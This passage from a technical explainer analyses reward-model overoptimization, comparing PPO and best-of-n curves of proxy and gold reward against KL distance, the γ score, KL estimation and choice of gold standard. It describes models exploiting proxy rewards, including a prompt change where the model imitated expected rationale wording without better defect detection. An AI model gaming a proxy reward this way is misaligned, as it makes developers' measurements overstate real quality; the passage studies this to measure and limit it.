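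The peak KL from best-of-n is a poor predictor of the peak KL for PPO. Suppose PPO reaches the same pairs of proxy and gold reward as best-of-n does with Model B, but at three times the distance d. The peak gold reward is still 0.80, but the peak KL is 36 nats instead of 4. A developer who stopped PPO at 4 nats because best-of-n peaked there would get a gold reward of only 0.44.

Scores that measure area over KL have the same problem. With the range limit fixed at k = 2, the proxy version of γ would be 0.38 for this PPO run and 0.75 for best-of-n. Raising k to 6 for PPO would make the two values equal, but only because the example stretches the whole KL axis by the same factor. Real PPO curves have a different shape, so no single correction factor would work.

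PPO and best-of-n looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it then peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. The peak gold score therefore carries over more easily than the peak KL, but it also changes with the optimizer.

Maximizing a reward does not inherently require as much KL as PPO uses. The exponentially tilted policy introduced earlier has the highest expected proxy reward for a given KL distance. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, this policy gains about 1.41d standard deviations of proxy reward, only slightly more than the 1.3d that best-of-n gains. Beirami and colleagues also found that best-of-n nearly achieved the best possible win rate at each KL distance in an example with three possible answers. Most of PPO's extra KL must therefore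 come from how training reaches the high-reward policy.

The tilting experiment by Aouad and colleagues provides only limited evidence about reinforcement learning. Tilting and best-of-n both chose from the same 8,192 answers per prompt and could not generate new ones. They gave similar results, which shows that the finding does not depend on the exact selection rule, but the team leaves tests with actual policy training to future work.

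When a policy writes new answers, the reward model may be wrong about them in new ways. Ackermann and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to the initial policy's answers is statistically inconsistent for the updated policy. This means that more comparisons of the same kind would not necessarily make the reward model's parameters right for the new answers.

The differences between reward models can also be much smaller under PPO than under best-of-64. With Kim and colleagues' Mistral policy, accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 56.2% under best-of-64, but only from 26.0% to 30.2% after PPO. Skywork-o1 beat InternLM2 7B by 10.2 percentage points under best-of-64, but both reached 29.4% with PPO. γ partly predicts the order of the PPO results, but it is a poor predictor of the size of the gains.

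#### Optimizers with other settings

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, a KL penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping early would. In their setup, the peak KL and peak gold score therefore carry over between penalty strengths if the run reaches the peak. The end score does not carry over, because it depends on where the run stops.

Even without a KL penalty, PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its movement away from the initial policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and the team did not know why. Two runs with the same KL penalty but different update limits could therefore have different curves.

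Some methods have no single measure of optimization strength. Soft best-of-n, for example, has one setting for the number of answers, n, and another for how strongly it favors high proxy rewards. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound on the method's gold reward in which stronger selection increases the possible gain but also the damage from proxy errors. For each n, the bound is therefore best at an intermediate selection strength. Because gold reward depends on both settings, the KL at which it peaks can differ depending on how the two are varied.

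Developers can also optimize the prompt instead of the policy's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case from a 2026 study by Wahi in which one prompt change raised a score for the model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model imitated the expected wording but did not identify defects more precisely. One measurement before the change and one after it don't give a curve from which to calculate a peak or an area, but comparing the proxy with the gold standard still reveals the problem.

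### How well does KL measure optimization?

KL distance measures every change in the policy's answers, including changes that affect neither reward. Suppose the initial policy opens one answer in 50 with a particular greeting, and training makes it do so every time. If the greeting has no effect on the rest of the answer or on either reward, this adds log 50, or 3.9 nats, to the KL distance. A gold reward that would otherwise peak at 4 nats now peaks at 7.9. Conversely, Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behavior while adding little KL distance.

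The direction of the divergence matters too. The usual KL distance averages over the optimized policy's answers, while the reverse distance averages over the initial policy's answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives a limit for the reverse distance, which for best-of-n is n − 1 − log n. At n = 150, the usual distance is 4 nats and the reverse distance is 144 nats. The reverse distance is so large because best-of-n assigns very low probability to most of the initial policy's answers.

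#### Formula and estimate

The best-of-n formula can overstate the KL distance. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no answer has a probability above δ, the overstatement is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ equal to one in a million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats.

The error can be much larger for a policy with few likely answers. If a prompt has 100 equally likely answers with different proxy rewards, the formula overestimates the distance by only about 0.1 nats at n = 150. At n = 1,000, it gives 5.9 nats, but the true distance is 4.6 nats and cannot grow further. In an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter chat model, the formula's estimate was clearly too high by n of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

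Two policies can therefore have the same calculated KL at a given n but different true KL distances. The calculation will tend to overstate the peak KL more for the less varied policy. To correct for this, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the initial policy's probability of the selected answer. The correction can only move the best-of-n curve toward lower KL, so it would make PPO look even less efficient by comparison.

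For PPO, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the random error in the sampled estimate of KL divergence without introducing bias. The standard method uses the log-probability ratio of each sampled token. The proposed method instead calculates the exact KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at each position in the sampled answer. The estimate still depends on which answers the policy happens to write, but the choice of token at each position no longer adds noise to that position's contribution. This makes the peak KL for PPO more precise but does not make it comparable with one from best-of-n.

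#### Other horizontal axes

| Axis | Suitable for | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| KL distance or d | One optimization method on one policy | Changes that affect neither reward, errors in estimating KL |
| n | Best-of-n on any policy | PPO has no equivalent |
| Proxy reward | Different methods against one reward model | The proxy's unit, KL penalties |
| Training steps | Repeated runs with one training setup | Learning rate, policy size, reward variance |

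For best-of-n, n is exact. It is also the number of answers each prompt requires, which KL does not give. The same n applies the same selection pressure to any policy, whether or not its answers repeat.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward brings the PPO and best-of-n curves closer together, but each reward model has its own scale. Model A's gold curve peaks at a proxy reward of 1.94 and Model B's at 1.80, but doubling all of Model A's proxy scores would move its peak to 3.88. A KL penalty also moves the gold peak to a higher proxy reward, because the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance but not the gold reward.

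Training steps are easy to count, but a given number of steps doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in every run. After the same number of steps, Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy had moved a smaller KL distance than their 1.2-billion-parameter policy. A higher learning rate would also move the peak to an earlier step.

The peak gold score is the same on any of these axes, because changing the axis only moves the points sideways. Scores based on area do depend on the axis. Suppose best-of-n on Models A and B stops at d = 2.7, or n of about 4,000. With d on the horizontal axis, the proxy version of γ is 1.11 for A and 1.07 for B, so B looks better. With KL on the axis, the values are 1.24 and 1.28, so A looks better. The ranking changes even though the answers and rewards are identical, because an area over KL gives more weight to the later part of the curve.

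### A different gold standard

A new gold standard may differ only in its units, which rescales α, β, the peak gold score and the drop but leaves the peak KL unchanged.

Changing units cannot correct for differences in what gold standards reward. Suppose that one gold model penalizes padding more than another does, and that best-of-n adds padding in proportion to d². The two gold curves then have the same α but a different β. If the stricter model gives Model B's β of 0.20 and the other gives 0.15, the peak moves from 4 to 7.1 nats and its height rises from 0.80 to 1.07, even though the reward model and the selected answers are the same.

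The curve can peak at a different amount of optimization under a gold reward model than under a pass-or-fail test, even if the two never disagree about which of two answers is better. Suppose that with moderate optimization, every answer has a gold reward of 1. With stronger optimization, half the answers have a reward of 0 and the other half a reward of 3. The mean gold reward rises from 1 to 1.5, but if an answer needs a reward of at least 1 to pass, the pass rate falls from 100% to 50%.

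#### A gold reward model compared with correctness

The last column of the table shows γ for the Mistral policy with Skywork-o1 as the gold standard. Excluding Skywork-o1, these values have a rank correlation of 0.98 with those based on correctness, and 75 of the 78 pairs of reward models are in the same order under both standards. Skywork-o1 is a good substitute for checking the answers when ranking other reward models on these problems.

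The values carry over less well. They are 0.07 lower on average with the gold model than with correctness, and the difference is largest (0.15) for Qwen2.5-Math, the best of the 13 reward models. In the selection version of γ, using correctness as the gold standard means comparing each reward model with a perfect selector, while the gold model is a lower standard because it also makes mistakes.

A gold model also has a γ of zero when it judges itself, which guarantees it first place. On the Llama policy, the correctness-based values put Qwen2.5-Math ahead of Skywork-o1, but using Skywork-o1 as the gold standard necessarily reverses this order. Other reward models that share the gold model's mistakes would also benefit, though less.

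The published gold-model values for the Llama policy do not provide a second test. For 12 of the 13 other reward models, they equal the correctness-based value times 0.567, to within rounding. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to differ by such a constant factor, so one set was probably calculated from the other. The weakest reward model's γ falls from 1.018 to 0.577, but its selections are nearly random and should not look that good under another standard.

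A reward model used as the gold standard in one study can be a mediocre proxy in another. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as their gold standard for general instructions. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, ArmoRM ranked ninth of 14 reward models on the Mistral policy and tenth on the Llama policy. With best-of-64 on the Mistral policy, its accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 56.2% for Skywork-o1. A peak measured with ArmoRM as the gold standard may therefore not be a peak in correctness on mathematics problems, though these results don't show that ArmoRM is a bad judge of general instructions.

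Kim and colleagues calculated γ only for mathematics. For code and safety, they instead tested whether their benchmark design could predict best-of-16 performance. For code, where programs either pass their tests or fail, it predicted performance better than two existing benchmarks. For safety, a language model judged whether the policy had refused each request. Benchmark scores had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the best-of-16 results, but a straight line fitted the relationship poorly, which the team attributes to unstable judgments by the language model.
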